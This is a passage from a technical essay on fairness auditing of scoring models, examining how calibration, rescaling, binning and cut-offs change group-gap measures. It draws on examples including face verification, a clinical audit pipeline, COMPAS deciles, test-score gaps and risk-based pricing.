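Salvador and colleagues calibrated scores with group-specific maps and measured how the error-rate gaps changed. A face-verification model scores the similarity of two photographs, and a false positive is a match between two different people. With one of their models, at a cut-off that produced 5 percent false positives overall, false matches were 15 times as common among Black people as among white people.

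They compared eight methods, three of which matter here. The baseline uses the raw similarity. The "Oracle" method fits a separate calibration map to each demographic group. FairCal, their main proposal, sorts photographs into 100 clusters by visual features and fits a map to each cluster, so it needs no demographic labels. For each method, they chose the cut-off that gave a fixed overall false positive rate. A single map for everyone would have made no difference, since the cut-off would have moved with it.

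The table shows the average deviation in the groups' false-positive rates, in percentage points, when the overall rate is 1 percent. RFW and BFW are two sets of face photographs.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | Oracle | FairCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2), RFW | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| FaceNet (Webface), RFW | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| FaceNet (Webface), BFW | 2.42 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ArcFace, BFW | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

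Group maps narrowed the gap in three cases and widened it in the fourth. In the fourth case, error rates became less equal even though calibration within groups improved. The average calibration error across groups was 1.41 with the Oracle maps, compared with 2.57 with one shared calibrator.

The maps may not be the only cause. BFW includes pairs of photographs from different demographic groups, and the Oracle method gives all of these a score of zero. These pairs then produce no false matches, so a cut-off that keeps the overall rate of false matches at 1 percent can allow more of them within groups. RFW has only pairs of the same ethnicity, so its two rows are the cleaner test. FairCal's cluster maps can also reorder pairs within a demographic group, so its advantage on RFW doesn't come only from shifting whole groups' scores relative to each other.

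### Platt scaling in a clinical audit

KAISEN, a 2026 pipeline for auditing clinical risk models, provides a larger test of group-wise Platt scaling, using synthetic patients. The test covered 16 disease tasks with three random seeds each, for a total of 48 runs of 12,000 patients each. Each run trained boosted decision trees on 70 percent of the patients, fitted a Platt map for each type of health insurance on another 15 percent, and tested the result on the remaining 15 percent. The fitting step gave extra weight to some patients to balance the groups' measured characteristics.

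Their main outcome was the equalized-odds difference, which measures how far apart true- and false-positive rates are for the two insurance groups that differ most. It averaged 0.509 before calibration. Group-wise Platt scaling raised it by 0.009 on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.007 to 0.024. The difference fell in 19 runs, rose in 28 and stayed the same in one. Expected calibration error fell in 33 of the 48 runs, so the method improved calibration more often than it reduced the equalized-odds difference.

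In a smaller experiment with three seeds for each of two diseases, the equalized-odds difference rose from 0.602 to 0.681 for diabetes and fell from 0.443 to 0.411 for sepsis. The average can therefore hide changes in opposite directions. Six runs are too few to say that the diseases themselves explain the contrast.

The role of the cut-off matters here. KAISEN optimizes cut-offs only in a later stage, so the Platt comparison presumably applied one numerical cut-off before and after calibration. If that cut-off is c, a patient in group g passes after Platt scaling when their old log-odds exceed

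(log(c/(1 − c)) − β_g)/α_g.

Each group therefore has its own effective cut-off on the old scale, which is −β_g/α_g when c = 0.5. With a positive α_g, Platt scaling cannot push a group's true- and false-positive rates in opposite directions, although the developers suggest it can. Raising a group's effective cut-off lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, and lowering it does the reverse. The difference in rates between groups changes because their effective cut-offs move by different amounts, and because even an equal move can change it.

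That second effect occurs even when both groups' scores go through the same map. In the invented example, squaring everyone's scores and keeping a cut-off of 0.5 reduces the gap in positive rates from 0.25 to 0.207, because the cut-off rises to 0.707 on the original scale for both groups. If a's scores are squared but b's are raised to the power 1.5, the gap is 0.156. Of the total fall of 0.094, the fixed cut-off accounts for 0.043 and the difference between the maps for 0.051.

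KAISEN's figures combine these effects. It tested uncorrected scores, group-wise Platt scaling, and Platt scaling followed by group-specific cut-offs, but not a single Platt map shared by everyone. Testing a shared map at the same cut-off would have isolated the contribution of the separate maps. One sign that the separate maps had an effect is that the overall AUC rose by 0.004 on average, which a shared increasing map could not have caused.

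Sampling error probably explains some of the variation between runs. Even if sufficiency held exactly, two Platt maps fitted to separate samples would differ by chance and so would shift the groups relative to each other. Each run had only 1,800 patients for fitting, divided among four insurance groups.

The final stage set a cut-off for each group to minimize the equalized-odds difference, subject to a limit on lost accuracy. This lowered the difference in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average compared with the uncorrected scores. In principle, the Platt stage was not needed for this, because any set of group cut-offs on the Platt-scaled scores corresponds to a set on the raw scores. Both stages shift the groups' effective cut-offs relative to each other, but Platt scaling does so to best fit outcome rates within each group, an objective that does not favour equal error rates between groups.

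## Cut-offs, rounding and ties

A lender that converts its scores to a new scale with T makes the same decisions as before only if it also changes its cut-off from t to T(t). If it keeps the cut-off at t, it accepts everyone whose original score exceeds T⁻¹(t), which is a different cut-off unless T(t) = t.

The table shows both choices for the two invented groups.

| Scale | Cut-off | Same cut-off on the original scale | Positive rate, a | Positive rate, b | Gap |
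|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| s³ | 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.164 |
| s³ | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| √s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.188 |
| √s | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the lender keeps its cut-off at 0.5, cubing the scores makes it stricter and taking their square root makes it more lenient. The gap shrinks in both cases only because it was largest at 0.5 on the original scale. If the lender kept a cut-off of 0.2 instead, cubing the scores would widen the gap from 0.16 to 0.243.

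If the cut-off is fixed, a change of scale can turn parity into a large gap. Han and colleagues give an example in which one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts one person from each group. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second, a gap of 0.5 (they print 0.67, which looks like an error). Raising every score to the power 1.3 and keeping the cut-off at 0.5 has the same effect, because 0.55 becomes 0.46 and 0.65 becomes 0.57.

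To address this fragility, Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, ask for parity at every cut-off at once, as strong demographic parity does. They also show that the gap at a cut-off t between 0 and 1 is at most ε × min(t, 1 − t), where ε is the largest difference between the groups' densities. For the invented groups, ε is 1, so the bound at 0.5 is 0.5, twice the true gap of 0.25. Cubing the scores leaves the gap at the converted cut-off at 0.25, but the bound becomes infinite because the difference between the densities grows without limit near zero.

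Keeping the same numerical cut-off after applying T can be the right choice. If T corrects badly calibrated probabilities, a lender that wants to accept everyone with at least an even chance of repaying should keep its cut-off at 0.5 and expect different people to pass.

### Accepting a fixed share

Some institutions have a fixed number of places instead of a fixed cut-off. If a college admits the top quarter of its applicants, a change of scale doesn't affect who it admits, and it has no cut-off to convert, because it selects applicants only by their ranking.

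In the example, with equal group sizes, the top quarter of all applicants score above 0.634. They include 36.6 percent of group a and 13.4 percent of group b. Cubing the scores moves the cut-off to 0.255 but leaves the same people in the top quarter.

This rule depends on who applies. Han and colleagues point out that the numbers of applicants and places at a college change from year to year, which moves the cut-off. If the college above had places for only a tenth of its applicants, the gap would fall from 0.232 to 0.142, with both groups' score distributions unchanged. The rule also needs a ranking without ties at the cut-off. If thirty people share the cut-off score and only twenty places remain, the college needs a lottery or some other criterion.

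### Why merging scores cannot widen the largest gap

Rounding creates such ties because it is a merging map, a non-decreasing function M that gives some different scores the same value. M never puts a lower scorer above a higher one, so the people at or below any cut-off on the new scale are either everyone who scored s or less on the old scale, for some s, or everyone who scored strictly less than s. In the first case, the CDF gap equals the old gap at s. In the second, it equals the limit of the old gaps as the cut-off approaches s from below. Neither can exceed the largest old gap, so the largest CDF gap stays the same or falls.

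Five equal bins on [0, 1] leave cut-offs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which lowers the largest gap in the example from 0.25 to 0.24. A single cut-off at 0.8 lowers it to 0.16. Two equal bins keep the full 0.25 because their one boundary, 0.5, is where the gap is largest, so more bins do not always preserve more of the gap. Adding bins is certain not to lower the gap only if the existing boundaries are kept.

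If the two groups are equally large and each of n bins holds a share 1/n of the population, the loss is at most 1/n, or 0.1 for deciles. This is because some bin boundary lies within a share 1/(2n) of the population from the cut-off where the gap peaks. Moving a cut-off past a share δ of the population changes the gap by at most 2δ, and the change is that large only if all of those people belong to one group. In the example, the loss is less than 0.001.

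By contrast, merging scores can raise or lower the AUC between groups. It turns some comparisons between a member of a and a member of b into ties, which count as half. The AUC falls if a had the higher score in most of those comparisons and rises if b did. In the example, a tends to score higher than b within every interval of the scale, so merging always lowers the AUC, from 0.667 to 0.66 with five equal bins and to 0.58 with a single cut at 0.8. When the CDFs cross, the position of the cut can determine which group appears to score higher. In the earlier case where each of b's scores is distributed like the median of three draws from a, the AUC is exactly 0.5, but a single cut at 0.75 raises it to 0.547 and a single cut at 0.25 lowers it to 0.453.

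Binning also changes the rank-weighted gap, in a direction that depends on the scale. With five equal bins, the gap rises from 0.167 to 0.176 on a repayment scale, but falls to 0.144 if the lender uses the same bins to report the risk of default. The results differ because, when a person's own score serves as the cut-off, everyone else in that bin fails on the repayment scale but passes on the default scale.

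### Where merging happens

Isotonic regression, a common calibration method, fits the non-decreasing function of the score that best matches the outcomes. Wherever the outcome rate falls as the score rises, it pools the neighbouring scores and gives them all their average outcome. Suppose five borrowers, from lowest to highest score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first gets 0, the second and third are in the wrong order and both get 0.5, and the last two both get 1, so five distinct scores become three. Lightrun's *Isotonic calibration changes rank-based test metrics values*, a copy of a bug report about the Python library scikit-learn, gives these ties as the reason a model's AUC changes after isotonic calibration but not after Platt scaling.

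Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with that bin's outcome rate. If a higher bin has a lower rate than a bin below it, the two bins swap order. The map then reorders people as well as creating ties, so the largest gap can rise.

Rounding scores to whole numbers is usually harmless if the units are small. On the credit scale used earlier, where 30 points double the odds, rounding lowers the largest gap in the example by less than 0.00001.

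Rounding in computer arithmetic can make different scores identical. The function that converts log-odds x to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), is strictly increasing in exact arithmetic, but it returns exactly 1 once x passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. Probabilities near 0 don't merge this way, because computers store very small numbers much more finely than numbers close to 1. A model that produces extreme log-odds can therefore give its highest-scoring applicants identical probabilities while still separating its lowest-scoring ones. Storing log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this.

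### COMPAS deciles

Courts that use COMPAS see a score that merges ranges of raw scores, as the vendor, Northpointe, explains in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The model produces a raw score, which for general reoffending runs from about −2.8 to 1.9, with higher meaning riskier. Northpointe ranks the raw scores of a reference population, the norm group, and divides them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A defendant's decile is the part their raw score falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Ten deciles allow nine cut-offs but three levels allow only two, so a judge who sees only the levels can act only on the gaps at those two cut-offs.

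Some of the tool's other scales are too coarse to split the norm group into ten deciles. On the scale for past non-compliance, about 30 percent of the norm group score 0. That is enough people to fill the first three deciles, but the guide assigns them all to decile 1. On the scale for current violence, the lowest possible score covers the first seven deciles.

By default, the guide compares women with women and men with men, so a woman and a man with the same raw score can get different deciles. Within the norm group, men and women should have nearly the same distribution of deciles, however far apart their raw scores are. An audit of deciles by sex would therefore reveal very little about the model. When everyone's raw score goes through the same table, deciles are an ordinary merging map and cannot widen the largest gap between any two groups, so an audit by race is safer within one sex,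 where the table is shared, than across both.

The published data also contain scores that no non-decreasing map from raw scores to deciles could produce. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, checked the conversion in the records of more than 11,000 people from Broward County that ProPublica obtained. One man with a raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending is in decile 7, while another with a lower score, 0.11, is in decile 8. By the paper's measure, only 23 percent of the general reoffending records are consistent with all the others. The other 77 percent are not necessarily wrong, because one badly misplaced record can conflict with thousands of correct ones.

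The conversion for violent reoffending is perfectly consistent, but its cut-points differ from the guide's. A raw score of −1.4 falls in decile 1 in the Broward data, whereas the 2012 table for the composite norm group would put it in decile 7.

Van Woerkom and colleagues list several possible causes, including a faulty conversion, changes to the scale over the years, different norm groups and raw scores attached to the wrong people. If the county chose norm groups person by person, they should have disturbed the order on the violent scale too, so the intact order there is evidence against that cause. It also suggests that men and women in Broward shared one table for the violent scale, despite the guide's default. The largest gap in deciles is therefore a lower limit on the gap in raw scores for violent reoffending. This does not hold for general reoffending, and the gaps that Becker and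 colleagues measured on COMPAS's ten-point scores may not describe the underlying raw scores.

Merging scores also reduces accuracy. *The Impact of Model Output Transformations on ROC*, a blog post, uses the same data to calculate the model's AUC. For general reoffending, the AUC is 0.725 with raw scores, 0.714 with deciles and 0.678 with the three levels. In the post's simulations, ten equal-sized bins lower the AUC by only about 0.003, so merging into equal tenths would not normally explain all of COMPAS's 0.011 drop from raw scores to deciles. The faulty conversion may be part of the reason, but the AUC also drops by 0.008 on the violent scale, where the conversion keeps the scores in order.

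A table of deciles can also change while the model stays the same. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report for Wisconsin's corrections department, compares the state's assessments with the national norm group. Scores were lower than the norm in the community sample and higher in the prison sample. The draft recommends switching to Wisconsin norms and suggests adding new assessments every August, which could change the cut-points each year. If the state gave each setting its own norms, people in the community would tend to move up the deciles and prisoners would tend to move down, even if their answers stayed the same. Black people made up 21 percent of the community sample and 40 percent of the prison sample, so racial gaps in deciles could change too.

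### Smoothing and histograms

An auditor sees only a sample of scores. The largest gap between the groups' CDFs in that sample depends only on the order of the group labels when the scores are sorted, so a strictly increasing change of scale leaves it exactly the same at any sample size.

In theory, no invertible transform changes Han and colleagues' ABPC, the area between two density curves. But a list of separate scores has no density until someone smooths it. To estimate ABPC, they replace each score with a small bump of a fixed width, the bandwidth, and add up the bumps. This is equivalent to adding random noise from the same distribution to every score. The noise blurs scores together where they are crowded and has little effect where they are spread out. A nonlinear rescaling shifts where the scores are crowded, so the estimate changes. Choosing the bandwidth in proportion to the standard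 deviation removes the effect of the units, but not the effect of nonlinear rescaling.

Crowding may matter in one of Han and colleagues' own results. They trained a model on the Adult income data to hide the sex of the people it scored. Its gap in average scores was 0.006, but its ABPC averaged 0.88 out of a maximum of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.43 over ten runs. The model accepted men and women at almost the same rate and was about nine points less accurate than the ordinary model. Perhaps it gave nearly everyone a similar low score. Two narrow spikes side by side can have a large area between them even when their averages are almost equal, and the bandwidth then strongly affects how much they seem to overlap.

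Education researchers use a histogram version. The Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD), which Verger and colleagues (2024) study in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*, compares the predicted probabilities that a model gives two groups of students. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into m bins of equal width, takes the difference between the groups' shares in each bin, and adds up the absolute values:

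MADD = Σ |share of group 0 in bin k − share of group 1 in bin k|.

It runs from 0, for identical histograms, to 2, for histograms that do not overlap.

In the invented example, the gap between the CDFs rises to one peak and then falls, so MADD is twice the largest gap at any bin boundary. With ten bins, MADD is 0.50 on the original scale, which is also the exact area between the densities. On the scale s⁹ it drops to 0.35, because the first bin now holds everyone whose original score was below 0.774. With 45 bins on that scale, it is 0.45.

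Narrower bins reduce the problem but add noise. If no two students have exactly the same score, sufficiently narrow bins hold one student each, and MADD equals 2 even for two random halves of the same class. Verger and colleagues prove that, for smooth densities, the best bin width is of the order of

((√n₀ + √n₁) / √(n₀n₁))^(2/3),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. With 500 students in each group this is 0.2, or five bins. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the shape of the densities, so they search for a range of widths over which MADD barely changes. A change of scale alters the shape and can break the smoothness condition as well. After cubing, for instance, group a's density has no upper limit near zero.

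A simple fix is to pool the two groups and choose bins that each hold the same number of people, because each bin then keeps the same members on every scale. In the example, ten such bins give 0.499. Smoothing the pooled ranks instead of the scores would fix ABPC in the same way.

### Sampling error

Invariance does not protect a gap from chance. Ćmiel and Ledwina (2025), in *Diagnostic tools for exploring differences in distributional properties between two samples*, work with the gap between two sample CDFs at each percentile p of the combined sample. If the groups have m and n members and the same continuous distribution, the standard deviation of this gap is approximately

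√(p(1 − p)) × √((m + n)/(mn)).

With 500 people in each group, the standard error at the median is 0.032. The formula does not depend on the distribution of the scores, so the same error limits apply on every scale.

The largest gap needs a wider margin, since it is the worst of many. For large samples from the same distribution, the KS distance exceeds

1.36 × √((m + n)/(mn))

only about 5 percent of the time. The limit is 0.086 for two groups of 500 and 0.27 for two groups of 50, so the gap of 0.25 in the example could pass for chance in the smaller audit. A large majority group does not help much: with 50 people in one group and 5,000 in the other, the limit is still 0.19. Even without any real difference, two groups of 500 show an average KS distance of about 0.055. On rounded scores the same limit is cautious, because merging can only lower the measured distance.

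Ćmiel and Ledwina also show where along the ranking two samples differ. They divide the gap at each percentile by √(p(1 − p)), so that its random variation is about equal everywhere, and plot the results as bars with error limits for each tenth of the combined sample. In data on nerve cells from the visual cortex of cats, the bars for one pair of samples, with 101 and 48 cells, crossed the limits in the lowest two tenths and the highest tenth, although a test of the whole distribution was not significant at the 5 percent level. The limits allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each tenth, so some false alarms are likely across all ten.

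Beare and Kaji establish when the usual large-sample methods work for the P–P curve. Let R be the true curve and R_n the curve estimated from a sample of n pairs. They prove that the distribution of √n(R_n − R) approaches a fixed limit as n grows if and only if R is absolutely continuous, where the distance between curves is their average vertical difference. Roughly, absolute continuity means that R has no jumps and that adding up its slopes recovers the whole curve. Under this condition, the limit is Gaussian, and an auditor can estimate its spread with the bootstrap, which recalculates the curve on random resamples of the data. They also indicate how to adapt the proof to two separate samples of different sizes, the usual case in an audit.

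The invented groups meet the condition because R(u) = 2u − u² is smooth. Two normal distributions with different means and equal variances also meet it. Some earlier theorems excluded this case because the slope of R grows without limit at one end.

Fully binned scores fail because R is then a step function. In a sample, each step falls too far left or right by an amount of order 1/√n. Between the step's true and estimated positions, the error is as large as the step. Multiplying the error by √n produces a spike that gets taller and narrower as n grows, so its area does not shrink to zero and the scaled error curve does not converge.

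Whether partial ties matter can depend on which group is the reference. Suppose half of group a scores 0 and the rest are uniform between 1 and 2, while group b is uniform between 0 and 2. With group a as the reference, R is 0 up to u = 1/2 and then jumps to 1/2, so the theorem's condition fails. With group b as the reference, R is flat at 1/2 and then rises along the diagonal without a jump, so the condition holds. An auditor with such data can choose the group without ties as the reference.

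With deciles, no choice of reference group removes the steps, but an auditor doesn't need the whole curve. Only nine cut-offs exist, and the gap at each is a difference between two proportions, with standard error

√(F_a(1 − F_a)/m + F_b(1 − F_b)/n).

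## When the size of a score should count

The largest CDF gap, the rank-weighted gap and the AUC between groups all ignore how far apart two scores are. Researchers disagree about whether a fairness measure should ignore this, largely because they have different uses of the score in mind.

### The case for ignoring distance

Becker and colleagues argue that it makes no difference whether a lender stores a logistic regression's output as probabilities or as log-odds. Whoever receives the score will most likely write their rules for the version they get, so applicants get the same treatment and the same unfairness either way. If a gap differs between the two versions, the difference reflects the units. A firm can also manipulate such a gap by choosing the scale. Ho and Haertel similarly recommend scale-free comparisons of school tests, because many test scales can't be defended as having equal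 intervals.

The argument does not cover a lender that changes the scale but keeps its old numerical cut-off.

### The case for counting it

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* sets out two properties that a fairness measure should have. The first is continuity, meaning that a small shift in scores should change the measured gap only slightly. If everyone in one group earns x and everyone in the other earns x + ε, the measured gap should shrink to zero as ε does. The second is that the measure should change under any increasing transformation of the scores other than adding a constant.

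Continuity alone rules out almost every invariant measure. A change of scale can turn any positive income difference ε into any other, so an invariant measure must give the same value for all of them. Continuity requires that value to approach zero as ε does, so it must be zero even though every member of one group outscores every member of the other. The largest CDF gap is discontinuous because it equals 1 for every positive ε but 0 when ε is 0.

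The area gap in this example is ε, and the framework includes a proof that the area gap has both properties. The second part of the proof shows that each such transformation changes the area gap for some pair of groups, but not necessarily every pair. For instance, squaring the scores of the two invented groups leaves their area gap at 1/6.

Continuity matters in practice because some models give many people the same score, which makes their CDFs jump. Suppose a model gives everyone 0.300, and retraining moves group b to 0.299. The largest CDF gap jumps from 0 to 1, while the area gap rises only to 0.001. If a lender's cut-off falls between the two scores, the lender accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the gap in acceptance rates is 1, the largest CDF gap. If the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, it separates the groups one time in a thousand, so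 the expected gap is 0.001, the area gap.

The income example is persuasive because people spend income, so its units matter to them. Few people care about the units of a credit score. Franks and Miroshnikov, who both worked on the framework, later included an invariant measure for auditors who want to assess bias in the ranking.

### Two price lists with the same ranking

Becker and colleagues themselves mention a use in which distances matter. Instead of leading to a yes-or-no decision, a score may set the cost of a product, a practice known as risk-based pricing. Suppose a lender charges each borrower a yearly fee, in dollars, that falls as the score s rises. It is choosing between two price lists:

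flat list: 392 + 24(1 − s)²

steep list: 1,200(1 − s)²

In the invented example, (1 − s)² averages 1/3 in group a and 1/2 in group b.

| | Flat list | Steep list |
|---|---|---|
| Range of fees | $392 to $416 | $0 to $1,200 |
| Average fee, group a | $400 | $400 |
| Average fee, group b | $404 | $600 |
| Extra paid by b, on average | 1% | 50% |
| Median fee, group a | $398 | $300 |
| Median fee, group b | $404 | $600 |
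| Largest CDF gap | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rank-weighted gap | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| AUC between groups (lower fee wins) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Standardized mean difference | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A borrower's fee on the steep list is 50 times the amount left after subtracting $392 from their fee on the flat list. The two lists rank everyone identically, so every invariant measure has the same value for both. The standardized mean difference also fails to distinguish them, because it removes the units, which here are dollars that borrowers have to pay. The same problem arises when a score sets a drug dose or the size of a loan.

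The example does not refute Becker and colleagues' argument about units. If the lender stored its scores as log-odds and rewrote its fee formula to match, every borrower would pay the same fee as before, so the gap in average fees does not depend on the score's units. But an auditor has to measure that gap from the fees, because it cannot be calculated from the ranking alone.

The fee formula also settles how much each cut-off should count. If the fee π(s) falls smoothly as the score rises, then

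average fee in b − average fee in a = ∫ (F_b(s) − F_a(s)) × (−π′(s)) ds.

This is the mean-gap formula from earlier, with the slope of the price list as the weight. On the steep list the weight is 2,400(1 − s) and the integral is 200. On the flat list the weight is one fiftieth as large at every score, so the integral is 4. A yes-or-no decision is the extreme case, in which all the weight falls on one cut-off.

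Measuring in dollars still leaves a choice between differences and ratios. If the lender added $1,000 to every fee on the steep list, group b would still pay $200 more on average, but that would be 14 percent more instead of 50 percent.

### Anchoring a scale to an outcome

Auditors often do not know the fee formula. The company that builds a score may not be the one that uses it, and financial firms assess a model before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Auditors can instead anchor the scale, which means replacing each score with the average, for people with that score, of some later outcome that matters in its own right.

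Calibration ties scores to repayment rates, so the gap between two groups' mean scores is a gap in their expected repayment rates. This gap is the same for every calibrated model, so it describes the borrowers and cannot help an auditor choose between two such models.

Bond and Lang (2017), in *The Black-White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, applied the idea to school tests. They had tried many scales in their earlier rescaling study, but here they used one, replacing each combination of grade and test score with the average education that children with that result eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the black-white gap evolved over the first eight years of school. Socioeconomic differences could explain most or all of the gap.

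The correction matters because noise in a test biases an anchored gap. Suppose that each point of true achievement adds β years of schooling and that a test records achievement plus random error. Let ρ be the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true achievement. A high score is partly luck, so the line that best predicts schooling from the score has a slope of ρβ instead of β. The errors average out within each group, so two groups that differ by δ points in achievement also differ by δ points in average score. Their anchored gap is therefore

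ρβδ instead of βδ.

If the true gap is one year of schooling in every grade, and the test's reliability rises from 0.7 in kindergarten to 0.9 in third grade, the anchored gap appears to grow from 0.7 to 0.9 years. Standardized scores have a milder form of the same problem, because noise inflates the standard deviation and so multiplies the gap by the square root of the reliability. With the same reliabilities, auditors would see 84 percent of the true standardized gap in kindergarten and 95 percent in third grade. Bond and Lang think the widening racial gap in earlier studies probably reflects too much measurement error in the early grades.

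Penney (2014), in *Test Score Measurement, Value-Added Models, and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, lists other drawbacks. Adult outcomes take years to observe, and some children's are never observed, which can bias the sample. Outcomes also depend on people's preferences. Someone who leaves school early to become an electrician may have little education and high earnings, while a social worker may have the reverse, so the choice of anchor affects whose test scores look valuable. The form of the anchor can matter too. An extra $10,000 counts the same at every income if the anchor is earnings, but if the anchor is the logarithm of earnings, it counts about four times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $100,000. Penney nevertheless sees a significant advantage in concrete units such as years of education, which readers understand more easily than standard deviations.

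A shared anchor, like a shared calibrator, is accurate for both groups only if sufficiency holds. Here, sufficiency means that Black and white children with equal scores go on to complete the same amount of schooling on average.

### Comparing groups at a percentile

Penney's own method needs no anchor. It picks a percentile of everyone's scores, such as the median, and records only whether each pupil scored at or below it. A regression then estimates how much the share of such pupils differs between groups, with or without controls for family background. The method divides this difference by the regression's standard error, the typical size of the variation it leaves unexplained. It also divides every pupil's value by the density of scores at the chosen percentile. That density depends on the scale, but it changes the difference and the standard error by the same factor, so it cancels.

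For the two invented groups without controls, the pooled median is 0.382. About 38 percent of group a and 62 percent of group b score at or below it. These shares differ by 0.236, with a standard error of 0.486, so the normalized gap is 0.49 on every scale.

Using this standard error instead of the overall standard deviation also reduces what Penney calls the self-reference problem. The overall standard deviation includes the gap between the groups, so it depends on their relative sizes. A gap of one within-group standard deviation equals 0.98 overall standard deviations if the smaller group is 5 percent of the sample, but 0.93 if it is 20 percent. Penney's measure still depends partly on relative group sizes, because the pooled median does. If group b were 5 percent of the population, its normalized gap would be 0.50.

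Penney argues that the measure has "interval properties" under fairly weak assumptions and so solves the problem of scales that give only an order. The price lists are a counterexample to any broad reading of that claim, because the measure gives 0.49 for both even though the burdens differ. The published version, *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap* (Penney, 2017), also recommends the measure for a more modest purpose, checking that a result is not an artefact of the scale. The price lists do not count against that use.

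In the working paper, Penney applied the measure to the ECLS-K survey, controlling for family background. The results at the median were close to those earlier researchers got from average scores. In mathematics, the gap between Black and white pupils widened until third grade and then stayed about the same. By third grade, the gap was almost 0.4 in the lower part of the distribution and about 0.1 near the top.

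This is hard to reconcile with Bond and Lang's finding that how the gap evolved had no racial component. Noise affects invariant measures too, because it pulls two groups' rankings together just as it shrinks an anchored gap. But Penney reports reliabilities above 0.9 for all but one of the tests, too high for ordinary test noise to hide much of a gap. Perhaps Bond and Lang corrected for errors that a reliability figure does not capture, or the two studies' tests and controls may differ too much to compare directly.

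### How far from linear?

A researcher can also keep the original scale and report how much it would have to bend to overturn a result. Nielsen did this for achievement gaps. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, developed a version for survey questions with K ordered answers, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They measure how unequal the K − 1 spaces between neighbouring answers are:

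cost = standard deviation of the spaces / its largest possible value.

Equal spacing costs 0. A scale that puts its whole length between two neighbouring answers costs 1.

When two groups' CDFs cross, the smallest cost of reversing which group has the higher average is

|average CDF difference| / (√(K − 2) × standard deviation of the CDF differences),

provided that the rescaling it requires keeps the answers in order. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5, and b's CDF minus a's is 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.06 at the first four scores. Group a's average is 0.12 points higher. Reversing that costs at least 0.29, and the cheapest scale that erases the lead has spaces of 10, 19, 27 and 44 percent of its length.

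To find out how much nonlinearity is plausible, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to position sliders to show how they had understood the distances between answers. In their preferred estimate, average nonlinearity was 0.17, and they treat 0.15 to 0.20 as typical. They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60 percent of these estimates could change sign under some increasing rescaling, but only about 25 percent could do so under one with nonlinearity in the typical range. Reversals within that range were almost non-existent among the main estimates that were significant at the 5 percent level. Ratios between estimates were much less robust. Even a slightly nonlinear rescaling could substantially change the apparent effect of unemployment relative to that of income.

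Auditors of model scores can use the method, but not the benchmark of 0.15 to 0.20, which describes how people answer surveys. Converting the ten probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 into log-odds gives a value of 0.17. The same conversion gives about 0.40 for eleven probabilities: 0.001, every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.999. A routine change of units can therefore distort a model's scale far more than survey respondents typically distort a response scale.

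### Counting only cut-offs that someone might use

The disagreement narrows if auditors know roughly where the cut-offs will be. *Decision-centric fairness* restricts the area gap to cut-offs above a minimum τ:

∫ |F_a(s) − F_b(s)| ds, from τ to 1.

The range is set in scores, so the restricted gap depends on the scale in two ways. With τ = 0.7, the gap between the invented groups is 0.036. If a firm squares the scores and keeps τ at 0.7, the range excludes some of the old cut-offs and the gap falls to 0.021. If it converts τ to 0.49, the range includes the same cut-offs, but the gap rises to 0.058 because squaring stretches that part of the scale.

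The paper also considers the area between the density curves above τ, which would not change if τ were converted along with the scores. It argues for the CDF version because that version accounts for the distance between scores. If one group has more people near 0.85 and the other has more near 0.90, a cut-off is less likely to fall between them than if the scores were 0.75 and 0.90. This reasoning assumes that cut-offs are about equally likely anywhere on the score scale.

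For training models, the method sets the range in selection shares instead. It first trains a model with no fairness penalty and finds the share of people who score above τ. It then takes the top scorers in each group, using that same share for both, and penalizes the Wasserstein-1 distance between their scores. In the example, these would be the top 19.5 percent of a and of b. A change of scale affects the penalty but not who belongs to these sets.

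De Vos and colleagues, who developed the method, also tried a training penalty defined by τ, but it was unstable. Even a very small penalty led the model to score everyone below τ, leaving nobody in the range. A range defined as a share of people cannot become empty, because there is always a top 19.5 percent.

To make the measure fully invariant, an auditor has to use selection shares both for the range of cut-offs and for the weights within it. For the invented groups, the average gap across cut-offs that accept up to 19.5 percent of the pooled population is then 0.128 on every scale. Selection shares suit the main application of decision-centric fairness, in which budgets and staff limit how many people a firm can select. They are less suitable for a lender that accepts everyone whose expected profit is positive. Its cut-off is a repayment probability that changes with interest rates and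 losses, so the range of likely cut-offs should be set on the calibrated scale.

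## What this means for audits of scoring systems

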